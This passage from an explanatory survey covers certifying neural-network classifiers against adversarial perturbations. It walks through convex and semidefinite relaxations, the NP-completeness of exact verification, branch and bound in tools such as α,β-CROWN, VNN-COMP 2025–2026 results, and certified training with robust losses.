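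A verifier could instead relax several consecutive layers together. In the example, relaxing the whole network at once would give the right answer. Mao and colleagues make this approach fail by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the part of the network that produces U and the part that computes the sum. With enough extra layers, no group that the verifier relaxes together spans both parts. This is possible even if the verifier can relax 90% of the layers together, although the padded network must then be roughly ten times as deep. Only relaxing all layers at once is always exact, and computing that relaxation is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues call the result a universal convex barrier. They also extend it to the sigmoid and tanh, and have checked all their proofs in the Lean proof language.

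The theorem is a worst-case result. Any fixed relaxation of this kind fails on some network, but that network may look nothing like a trained classifier. Mao and colleagues also prove two positive results that single-neuron relaxations can't match.

Every ReLU network has an equivalent network that a layer-by-layer joint relaxation bounds exactly on the given input region. The proof adds layers at the end that clip each output to its true range, which leaves real outputs unchanged and keeps the relaxation within that range. This is circular as a verification method, because building the clipping layers requires the bounds that verification is meant to find. The result does show that exact joint bounds are possible for every continuous piecewise linear function, whereas the triangle relaxation already fails on max(x₁, x₂). For the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, a joint hull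 for one neuron per layer gives exact bounds without clipping.

The other result is about dividing the input region into smaller convex pieces. If every piece stays convex after every layer, the joint relaxation is exact on each piece, and the worst bound among the pieces is the exact answer. The running example meets this condition without any division because its hidden outputs already form a convex triangle. A single-neuron method that keeps dividing until no neuron can switch would need all four triangles of the input square. Mao and colleagues prove that, for exact bounds, the joint relaxation never needs more pieces than such a single-neuron method, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. However, a verifier used only for certification can stop dividing as soon as every margin is positive, which may happen much earlier, and each joint relaxation takes more computation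 than a single-neuron one.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way to keep the dependence between neurons is to relax products of their values. A ReLU satisfies three conditions exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z² = za

The last one forces z to be either 0 or a. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) starts from such a quadratic description. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables, such as z² or za, with a new variable and collects these in a large matrix. In the real network, each of these entries equals the product it replaces. The relaxation only requires that, for any weighted sum of the variables, the square computed from the matrix is at least the square of the sum's value. This condition makes the problem a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which general solvers exist.

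In the running example, let s₁ and s₂ be the matrix's values for the squares of a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. The condition z² = za is the same as (z − a/2)² = a²/4, so each neuron's output exceeds half its input by at most √s/2. Adding the two neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + (√s₁ + √s₂)/2.

The sum s₁ + s₂ is twice the sum of the squares of x₁ and x₂, so it is at most 4ε², and √s₁ + √s₂ is at most 2√2ε. The margin is therefore at least 1 − (1 + √2)ε, or about 1 − 2.41ε. This certifies class A for ε below 0.41, compared with 0.33 for the triangle and a true limit of 0.5. The improvement comes from the bound on s₁ + s₂, which limits the two neurons' inputs jointly.

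Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has only one neuron. For example, if a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, then at an input of 0 the triangle allows an output of up to 0.75, while the semidefinite conditions allow about 0.87. In general, though, *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) ranks semidefinite relaxations as tighter than linear ones and identifies cases where they are exact.

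Raghunathan and colleagues obtained the first useful certificates for a medium-sized MNIST network trained on PGD examples, at ε = 0.1. On some other networks, their relaxation gave tighter certificates than the relaxations used to train those networks. However, it needs a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron, so 10,000 neurons require 100 million entries. Chiu and colleagues say that semidefinite verifiers still require too much computation for networks larger than this, even with recent solvers and hardware. They are also too slow to compute the pre-activation bounds, and without tight bounds they lose much of their advantage in deep networks.

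### Euclidean balls and SDP-CROWN

Semidefinite relaxations are most useful for Euclidean balls, because a quadratic constraint describes such a ball exactly. SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) gets part of this benefit without solving a large semidefinite program. It derives the linear bounds that the semidefinite relaxation implies for a single layer and uses them in the ordinary backward pass.

The running example with a Euclidean ball of radius ε shows how this helps. The pair (a₁, a₂) then fills a disc of radius √2ε. α-CROWN encloses the disc in a square and uses the upper line a/2 + √2ε/2 for each neuron, which gives

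h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/2 + √2ε.

The constant √2ε is needed only at the corners of the square, which lie outside the disc. Since max(0, a) = a/2 + |a|/2, the constant only needs to be at least (|a₁| + |a₂|)/2, which is at most ε on the disc. SDP-CROWN can therefore keep the same slopes and reduce the constant from √2ε to ε. Since (a₁ + a₂)/2 = x₁ ≤ ε, the margin is at least 1 − 2ε, and this bound is exact. α-CROWN gives a looser bound of about 1 − 2.41ε.

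The example is favourable because the disc is centred on zero and the weights rotate and enlarge the ball without distorting it. Most weight matrices turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid that is long in some directions and narrow in others. SDP-CROWN encloses this in a larger ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. For example, if two neurons receive almost the same weighted sum, the pairs (a₁, a₂) fill a thin ellipse along the diagonal, and the enclosing ellipse is much wider than the thin one in the direction across the diagonal. Chiu and colleagues call this geometric loss. They also describe a functional loss, which arises because SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN, and these may fit the smaller set poorly when it isn't centred on zero.

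Their later affine-image version reduces both. It keeps the tilted ellipsoid as an additional constraint and optimises the slopes along with the constants. The exact semidefinite condition for the tilted shape would again require solving a large, dense matrix problem at every step, so the method uses a stricter condition that compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the sizes of the other entries in its row. This is quick to check on a GPU, particularly for convolutional layers, where most of the entries are zero. The bound may be looser as a result, but the certificates remain valid because any solution that meets the stricter condition also meets the exact one.

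The table shows the share of test images that each method certified against Euclidean perturbations and its average time per image. PGD gives an upper limit on what any verifier could certify.

| Network and radius | PGD limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2.3 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) |
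| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) |
| MNIST, Lipschitz-regularised, 0.3 | 84% | 0% (8.2 s) | 79.5% (32.7 s) | 82.5% (5.1 s) |

The network in the last row was trained with Lipschitz regularisation, which keeps its output from changing much faster than its input. A simple method that multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can amplify a change in its input certified 77% of the images for this network, taking one second per image. Most of SDP-CROWN's success on this network is therefore due to how it was trained. The simple method certified no images for the other three networks, so the gains in those rows come from the relaxation.

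For the networks without Lipschitz regularisation, Chiu and colleagues applied the tilted constraint only to the first layer, where it describes the set of neuron inputs exactly. Later layers carry the error accumulated in the layers before them. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the certified share is still 24 percentage points below the PGD limit. Splitting the undecided cases into subproblems, with up to 150 seconds per image, raised the certified share from 39.5% to 49%.

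## Deciding the cases the outer polytope leaves open

At ε = 0.4 no input can flip the running example, but the outer polytope gives a smallest margin of −0.2, so the verifier returns "undecided". A complete verifier continues until it either certifies the classification or finds an input that flips it. It works through on/off patterns because the network is linear for any single pattern, but this is difficult because there can be so many patterns.

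### How hard the exact question is

The exact problem is to decide, given a ReLU network, a perturbation ball and a rival class, whether some input in the ball has a margin of zero or less. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, and Shmuel and Katz state the same result for all networks with piecewise linear activations.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here "yes" means that a flip exists. The flip's on/off pattern is the proof, because solving one linear program shows whether that pattern contains a flip. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time.

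To prove this second part, one translates a known hard problem into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or not q or r". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems, SAT ReLU, that encodes such formulas as networks with one hidden layer. The same idea works for a classifier with two classes. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, so the ball has ε = ½ and its centre has every coordinate at ½. The margin is a sum of two kinds of terms:

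- Each clause contributes one neuron. For "p or not q or r" it is max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
- Each variable contributes max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1), which is the distance from p to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

No term is negative, so the margin reaches zero only where every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. At the centre of the ball, the clause neurons output 0 and each variable contributes ½, so the margin is positive. A flip therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. As this construction suggests, the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer, which Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021.

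The theorem is about algorithms that have to handle every network and every ball. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no such algorithm always finishes in polynomial time. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) cites a proof that even approximating the distance to the decision boundary is hard under the ℓ1 norm.

But NP-completeness doesn't mean that any particular network is hard to verify. If every neuron is stable, one backward pass settles the case, and if k neurons are unstable, solving 2ᵏ linear programs is always enough. Many specific problems have turned out to be manageable. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 neurons and five inputs. The first verification runs on them took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks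 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each. Four tools also solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which use random formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, within about 100 seconds each. Random formulas are often much easier than the worst case.

An input in the ball that flips the classification is itself a short proof that a flip is possible. Nobody knows a short form of proof that works for every safe ball, so a complete verifier may have to go through an enormous number of cases to prove that a ball is safe.

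### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Tjeng and colleagues wrote the exact question as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Stable neurons keep their linear equations. An unstable neuron with input a, output z and bounds l < 0 < u gets an extra variable δ, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ a − l(1 − δ)

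If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ a, which together with z ≥ a gives z = a. Since z ≥ 0, a cannot be negative, so the neuron is on. If δ = 0, the third inequality forces z to be 0. Since z ≥ a, a cannot be positive, so the neuron is off. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and the program's minimum is the true smallest margin.

The encoding becomes the triangle relaxation if δ may take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on z are then equal at δ = (a − l)/(u − l), where both are u(a − l)/(u − l), which is the triangle's upper line. A mixed-integer solver starts from this relaxed program and gradually forces each δ to 0 or 1. Tight pre-activation bounds help the solver because fewer neurons need a binary variable and the remaining triangles are smaller.

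In 2019, Jordan and colleagues described the approach as workable for fairly small MNIST networks. The approach also handles Euclidean balls if the solver accepts quadratic constraints. The α,β-CROWN verifier still uses the encoding on smaller networks and takes the bounds from α-CROWN.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) represent whether each neuron is on or off as a true-or-false variable and leave the linear inequalities to a separate arithmetic procedure. Suppose this procedure finds that no flip is possible with neuron 3 on and neuron 17 off. The solver records this as a new clause and skips every other pattern with that combination. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, works this way and uses fast bounds on the neurons for the arithmetic.

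### Growing a ball through the linear regions

Jordan and colleagues instead work in input space. Their method, GeoCert, finds the exact distance from x to the decision boundary by exploring the polytopes on which the network is linear. They proved that these polytopes fit together face to face, so each facet (a flat side) has at most one polytope beyond it. Except for special choices of weights, crossing a facet switches exactly one neuron on or off.

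GeoCert starts in the polytope that contains x and computes the distance from x to each facet, using a linear program for the ℓ∞ norm or a quadratic program for the Euclidean norm. It keeps these facets in a list and repeatedly takes the nearest one. If that facet lies on the decision boundary, its distance is the distance from x to the boundary, and the search ends. Otherwise, GeoCert crosses the facet and adds the facets of the polytope on the other side to the list.

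Every input closer to x than the nearest facet on the list lies in a polytope that GeoCert has already reached, and on the same side of the decision boundary as x. The distance from x to that facet is therefore a certified radius, and a user can stop the search at any time and use the current distance. The usual mixed-integer and SMT methods check one ε at a time and reuse none of that work for the next.

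In the running example, x = (0, 0) lies on both switching lines, so the first facets are at distance 0. GeoCert crosses them into all four parts of the plane. The nearest facets left on the list are then pieces of the decision boundary at distance 0.5, so the exact distance from x to the decision boundary is 0.5.

A polytope can have as many facets as the network has neurons, and each facet may need its own optimisation. Jordan and colleagues avoid many of these optimisations by using an upper bound on the distance, such as one from an attack. They can skip any facet farther away than the bound, and any neuron that is stable within it. The number of polytopes is a larger obstacle. Hanin and Rolnick's bound on that number has the number of inputs in the exponent, so GeoCert is best suited to networks with few inputs or to balls that cross few switching surfaces.

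### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound, which applies the fast relaxation to smaller and smaller parts of the problem. It keeps a list of subproblems, beginning with the whole ball, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for one subproblem, usually with a backward pass. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is settled and the verifier discards it.
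2. Otherwise, look for a real flip. The verifier runs the network on the input where the relaxation reached its minimum, and an attack such as PGD searches in parallel. Any input with a margin of zero or less ends the whole search.
3. If neither step settles the subproblem, choose an unstable neuron and split on it. One new subproblem adds the condition a ≥ 0 and sets z = a, and the other adds a ≤ 0 and sets z = 0.
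4. Put both on the list. If the list ever becomes empty, the bounds together are a certificate.

Splitting helps because it replaces a neuron's triangle with an exact equation. A subproblem with no unstable neurons is a linear program with no relaxation error, so the procedure always ends after at most 2ᵏ such subproblems, where k is the number of unstable neurons at the start. Most branches usually end much earlier. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, which have no on and off states, a verifier can instead split the neuron's input interval in two.

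In the running example at ε = 0.4, both neurons have bounds −0.8 and 0.8, and the triangle's upper line is a/2 + 0.4. The verifier first splits on h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

| Subproblem | Lower bound on 1 − h₁ − h₂ | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | −0.2 | Split on h₁ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.2 | Settled |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.2 | Split on h₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.2 | Settled |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.2 | Settled |

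If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, but h₂ is still bounded only by its triangle relaxation. The sum h₁ + h₂ can then be as high as 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.4, which is 1.2 at the corner (0.4, 0.4), so the lower bound on the margin stays at −0.2. The triangle allows h₂ to be 0.4 at that corner, although its true value there is 0.

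Splitting on h₂ removes this error. The margin is 1 − x₁ − x₂ with h₂ off and 1 − 2x₁ with h₂ on, and both are at least 0.2. The three settled cases cover the whole ball, so no flip exists. The same three cases rule out a flip for every ε below 0.5, each with a bound of 1 − 2ε.

The first split did not improve the overall bound, because one of the two halves had the same bound as the unsplit problem. This is common, so the choice of which neuron to split matters.

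A verifier can also split the input region. For the running example at ε = 0.4, cutting the ball in half at x₂ = 0 raises the bound from −0.2 to about −0.07. Cutting each half again gives four strips, with bounds of 0.08 for the inner two and 0.04 for the outer two. All four bounds are positive, which proves the case. Input splitting suits a network like ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but an image has too many coordinates to cut them all.

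The amount of splitting depends on how the network represents its function as well as on the function itself. For example, the competition problem set Relusplitter uses networks rewritten to make stable neurons unstable without changing any output. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools solved all 120 problems in this set, while a simple tool without splitting solved 43%.

### Better bounds for the subproblems

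The number of subproblems can double with each level of splitting, so tighter bounds near the top of the tree save a lot of computation. α,β-CROWN, which has won the last two competitions, adds three techniques to the backward pass.

The first, β-CROWN, uses the conditions that splitting adds. In the case a ≤ 0, an ordinary backward pass sets the neuron's output to zero but still minimises over the entire ball, including inputs where a is positive. β-CROWN gives each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. When a ≤ 0, βa is never positive, so adding it to the margin cannot raise the margin, and any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin.

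Suppose we want to bound 0.5 − (x₁ + x₂) in the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, with ε = 0.4. Over the whole ball, its minimum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. With β = 1, the added term β(x₁ + x₂) cancels −(x₁ + x₂), and the bound becomes 0.5, the true minimum for this case. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the β's and the slopes α together by gradient steps. Chiu and colleagues start each subproblem from the multipliers of the subproblem it was split from, and a few steps are then enough. With this method, a GPU can process many subproblems at once.

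Cutting planes are extra linear inequalities that remove part of the relaxation without removing any real flip. The joint limit h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε from the previous section is a cutting plane, and with it the running example needs no splitting. GCP-CROWN takes such inequalities from a mixed-integer programming solver and includes them in the backward pass, each with its own multiplier.

BICCOS derives its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has ruled out any flip with neuron 3 on and neuron 17 off. The binary variables for any remaining flip must then satisfy δ₃ ≤ δ₁₇. The verifier can impose this inequality on subproblems elsewhere in the tree, even ones where it has split neither neuron. SMT solvers learn clauses in the same way, but a linear inequality also tightens relaxations where the δ's are still fractions.

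Domain clipping, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025 under the name Clip-and-Verify, removes inputs that a bound has already shown to be safe. Before taking the minimum, a backward pass produces a linear lower bound on the margin as a function of the input. In the running example at ε = 0.4, this bound is 0.2 − x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.2, so a flip could only occur for x₁ between 0.2 and 0.4.

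On this smaller region, both neurons have bounds −0.2 and 0.8 instead of −0.8 and 0.8. Each neuron's upper line becomes 0.8a + 0.16, and adding the two gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.32 ≤ 0.96. The margin is at least 0.04, so clipping decides the case without a split. Kaulen and colleagues report that clipping can reduce the size of the problem and the running time by more than half when verifying networks used to prove that a control system is stable.

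None of this fully compensates for a poor relaxation. Chiu and colleagues compared methods with and without splitting on the ordinary MNIST network from the previous section, again with a Euclidean radius of 0.15:

| Method | Images certified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, no splitting | 3% | 2.3 s |
| β-CROWN | 29.5% | 109 s |
| BICCOS | 30.5% | 112 s |
| Affine-image relaxation, no splitting | 69% | 10 s |
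| Affine-image relaxation with splitting | 86.5% | 27 s |

β-CROWN, which adds splitting to α-CROWN, certified ten times as many images as α-CROWN alone. The affine-image relaxation certified more than twice as many as β-CROWN in a tenth of the time. On a larger MNIST network, at a perturbation radius of 0.3, β-CROWN and BICCOS reached the 150-second limit on every image and certified none. Both methods do better on ℓ∞ balls, which they were mainly designed for.

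### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and the limits for a set of related problems normally add up to at most six hours. A correct proof or a correct flip earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing, with no bonus for speed. The best tool on each set gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a set with 12 problems has as much weight as one with 1,000.

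In 2025, eight teams submitted tools to the competition and one later withdrew. The regular track had 16 sets of problems, each of which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and the extended track had 9. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT, a tool based on zonotopes, with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on the same design, which combines bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound.

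In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the competition had 24 regular sets and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,278.6. Its two developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. PyRAT came third, and NeuralSAT fell to fourth, partly because of penalties for wrong answers.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. Almost a third of the problems, however, come from a single set of small text classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Its results on image classifiers are more varied:

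| Image classifiers | Weights | Average time limit | Proofs | Flips | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 88.5% of 200 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 100% of 18 |
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 61.5% of 200 |
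| Traffic signs, three networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 80% of 45 |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny and the ball has ε = 1/255, yet more than a third of their cases remained undecided. Attention layers are harder to enclose than ReLUs. Another tool, ACT, returned "safe" for all 200 transformer problems. This result is hard to assess because the competition accepts a "safe" answer unless another tool finds a flip, and the organisers of this set had already removed almost all images with known flips. For the traffic sign networks, no tool proved any case safe.

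The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets leave out every image that plain CROWN can certify, so they measure how well a verifier handles cases that a simple relaxation leaves undecided. The baseline tool SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved none of the CIFAR-100 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

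SuperSimple found all 33 of the CIFAR-100 flips that α,β-CROWN found. On ordinary classifiers, an attack usually finds the flips, and the complete verifier is mainly needed to prove that no flip exists. But on a set of networks with flips deliberately hidden from PGD, SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Where verifiers still run out of time

The clearest figures on time-outs come from Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers. He trained six convolutional networks with recent methods for certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each pair consists of a standard seven-layer network, CNN-7, and a wider version of it. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

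| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

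Of the 60,000 cases, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. Running these one after another would take nearly 35 days and leave them all undecided.

Enough cases time out to affect comparisons between networks. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard network's, but if all the timed-out cases were safe, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which network is more robust.

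For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these cases, including 18 that had timed out. With six minutes per case, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

A larger ε makes any one network harder to verify, but the networks trained for 8/255 timed out much less often than those trained for 2/255. A likely reason is that training against a larger ball leaves fewer neurons unstable. The accuracy of the 8/255 networks is also more than 26 points lower.

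## Training classifiers that can be certified

The six networks in that experiment were comparatively easy to verify because Kaulen had trained them for certification. Networks trained only for accuracy rarely get certificates, partly because small changes can flip most of their decisions. Ordinary training also does nothing to keep neurons stable, so the bounds are loose even when no allowed change can flip the decision.

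Training on PGD examples makes a network less fragile but does not fix loose bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. It classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. A network trained the same way for ε = 8/255 kept 41.62% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified none of its images.

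### What training can change

The running example shows what a trainable weight can do for a certificate. Give both hidden neurons a threshold b:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − b), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − b)

The logits are still f_A = 1 − h₂ and f_B = h₁. With ε = 0.4 around the input (0, 0), three values of b give these smallest margins:

| b | Bounds on each neuron's input | Exact | Triangle | Box | Prediction at (0.8, 0) |
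|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | B |
| 0.4 | −1.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| 0.8 | −1.6 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |

Raising b moves the decision boundary away from (0, 0), so the exact margin grows. The bounds on it grow faster, because the neurons are on for less of their range and the relaxation adds fewer impossible outputs. At b = 0.8 both neurons are off throughout the ball, and even the box relaxation is exact.

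The last column shows the drawback of certified training. If the training set contains an example of class B at (0.8, 0), the original network classifies it correctly and the other two don't. Neurons that stay off around one input can't help separate it from its neighbours. The training therefore tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly.

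### The robust loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimise the total loss L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the training examples. To train for robustness, one would like to minimise the worst loss in each ball instead:

Σᵢ max { L(f(x′), yᵢ) : x′ ∈ B_ε(xᵢ) }

Finding the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an input found by PGD, which can't exceed the maximum and may be well below it. Wong and Kolter minimize an upper bound on the maximum, which guarantees that the true worst-case loss is no higher than the bound.

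Their Theorem 2 builds this bound from J, the lower bound on the margin that the backward pass computes. Write m_j(x′) for the margin of the true class y over a rival j, and J_j for its lower bound. For the cross-entropy loss the argument runs as follows:

1. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax or the loss. Subtract f_y(x′). The true class now has logit 0 and each rival j has logit −m_j(x′), so

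   L(f(x′), y) = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_j(x′))), with the sum over all rivals j.

2. Each term in the sum shrinks as its margin grows. Replacing a margin by a smaller number can therefore only raise the loss.

3. Everywhere in the ball, m_j(x′) ≥ J_j. Making this replacement for every rival gives

   L(f(x′), y) ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(−J_j)).

The right-hand side no longer depends on x′, so it also bounds the worst loss in the ball. Wong and Kolter call it the robust loss. The same steps work for any loss that stays the same when a constant is added to every logit and rises with a rival's logit. Standard software can differentiate every step in computing J from the weights, including the computation of l and u, so ordinary gradient methods can minimise the robust loss. If the robust loss on a training example falls below ln 2, about 0.69, every J_j must be positive, and the example has a certificate.

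Step 3 can overestimate the worst-case loss even when every J_j is exact, because the lowest margins for different rivals may occur at different inputs. Suppose a classifier has one input x between −1 and 1 and three classes with logits f_A = 2, f_B = x and f_C = −x. A's margin over B is 2 − x, which falls to 1 at x = 1, and its margin over C is 2 + x, which falls to 1 at x = −1. The highest loss at any single input is ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻³), about 0.35. The robust loss uses a margin of 1 for both rivals at once and comes to ln(1 + 2e⁻¹), about 0.55. This overestimate affects only training, because a certificate tests each rival separately and needs only that every J_j is positive.

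### The first results

Wong and Kolter trained small convolutional networks with this loss and compared them with networks of the same design trained in the ordinary way. Certified error, as before, is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have no certificate.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
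| MNIST, 0.1 | Robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Robust loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Robust loss | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. On MNIST, obtaining the guarantee lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The only comparable guarantee at the time, from a semidefinite method for networks with one hidden layer, limited the error to at most 35%. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the clean error more than doubled.

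The difference between the last two columns is the most that loose bounds could add to the certified error. On MNIST it is under 2 percentage points, so most images without a certificate are ones the network misclassifies or PGD can flip.

Training the MNIST network for 100 passes through the data took about five hours on one GPU, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. The network failed to learn at all from some random starting weights. Starting with ε = 0.05 and raising it to 0.1 over the first 50 passes fixed every failure that Wong and Kolter saw, and nearly all later methods also raise ε gradually.

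Wong and Kolter suggested random projections as one way to handle images too large for their method. Later in 2018, Wong, Schmidt and colleagues used that idea in *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* to train certified classifiers for CIFAR-10.

### Loose bounds that train better

Training a network to minimise the loosest bound on its worst loss, which comes from the box relaxation, often yields more certificates than minimising a tighter bound. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues gradually shifted the weight from the ordinary loss to the box loss during training, and got more certificates than others had with tighter relaxations. Box bounds are nearly useless on an ordinary deep network, but training can find weights that make them tight enough to certify classifications.

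In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations by using each one to train and certify the same small convolutional network on MNIST, with ε = 0.3. They calculated each relaxation's tightness score on an ordinary network, as the area under the curve of the certified share of images against ε.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Loss free of jumps | Low sensitivity |
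|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| Hybrid box | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

The hybrid box treats affine layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. It also certified the highest percentage on three other datasets, except with one fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and the hybrid box 40.4%.

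Training with the hybrid box did worse than training with the box, but tightness itself can't be the cause. The hybrid box is provably tighter on every network, so even on the best network that box training could produce, it certifies every image that the box does. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with the hybrid box, so gradient descent must have missed better weights.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, which are the last two columns of the table. A network with one weight w is enough to see both. Let the margin be max(0, x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the ReLU can reach zero, so the true smallest margin is 1. The relaxations give different answers:

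- The box gives 1 whatever w is.
- CROWN picks its lower line by comparing u = 1 + w with |l| = 1 − w. For w just below 0 it uses z ≥ 0 and the bound is 1. For w just above 0 it uses z ≥ a and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0.
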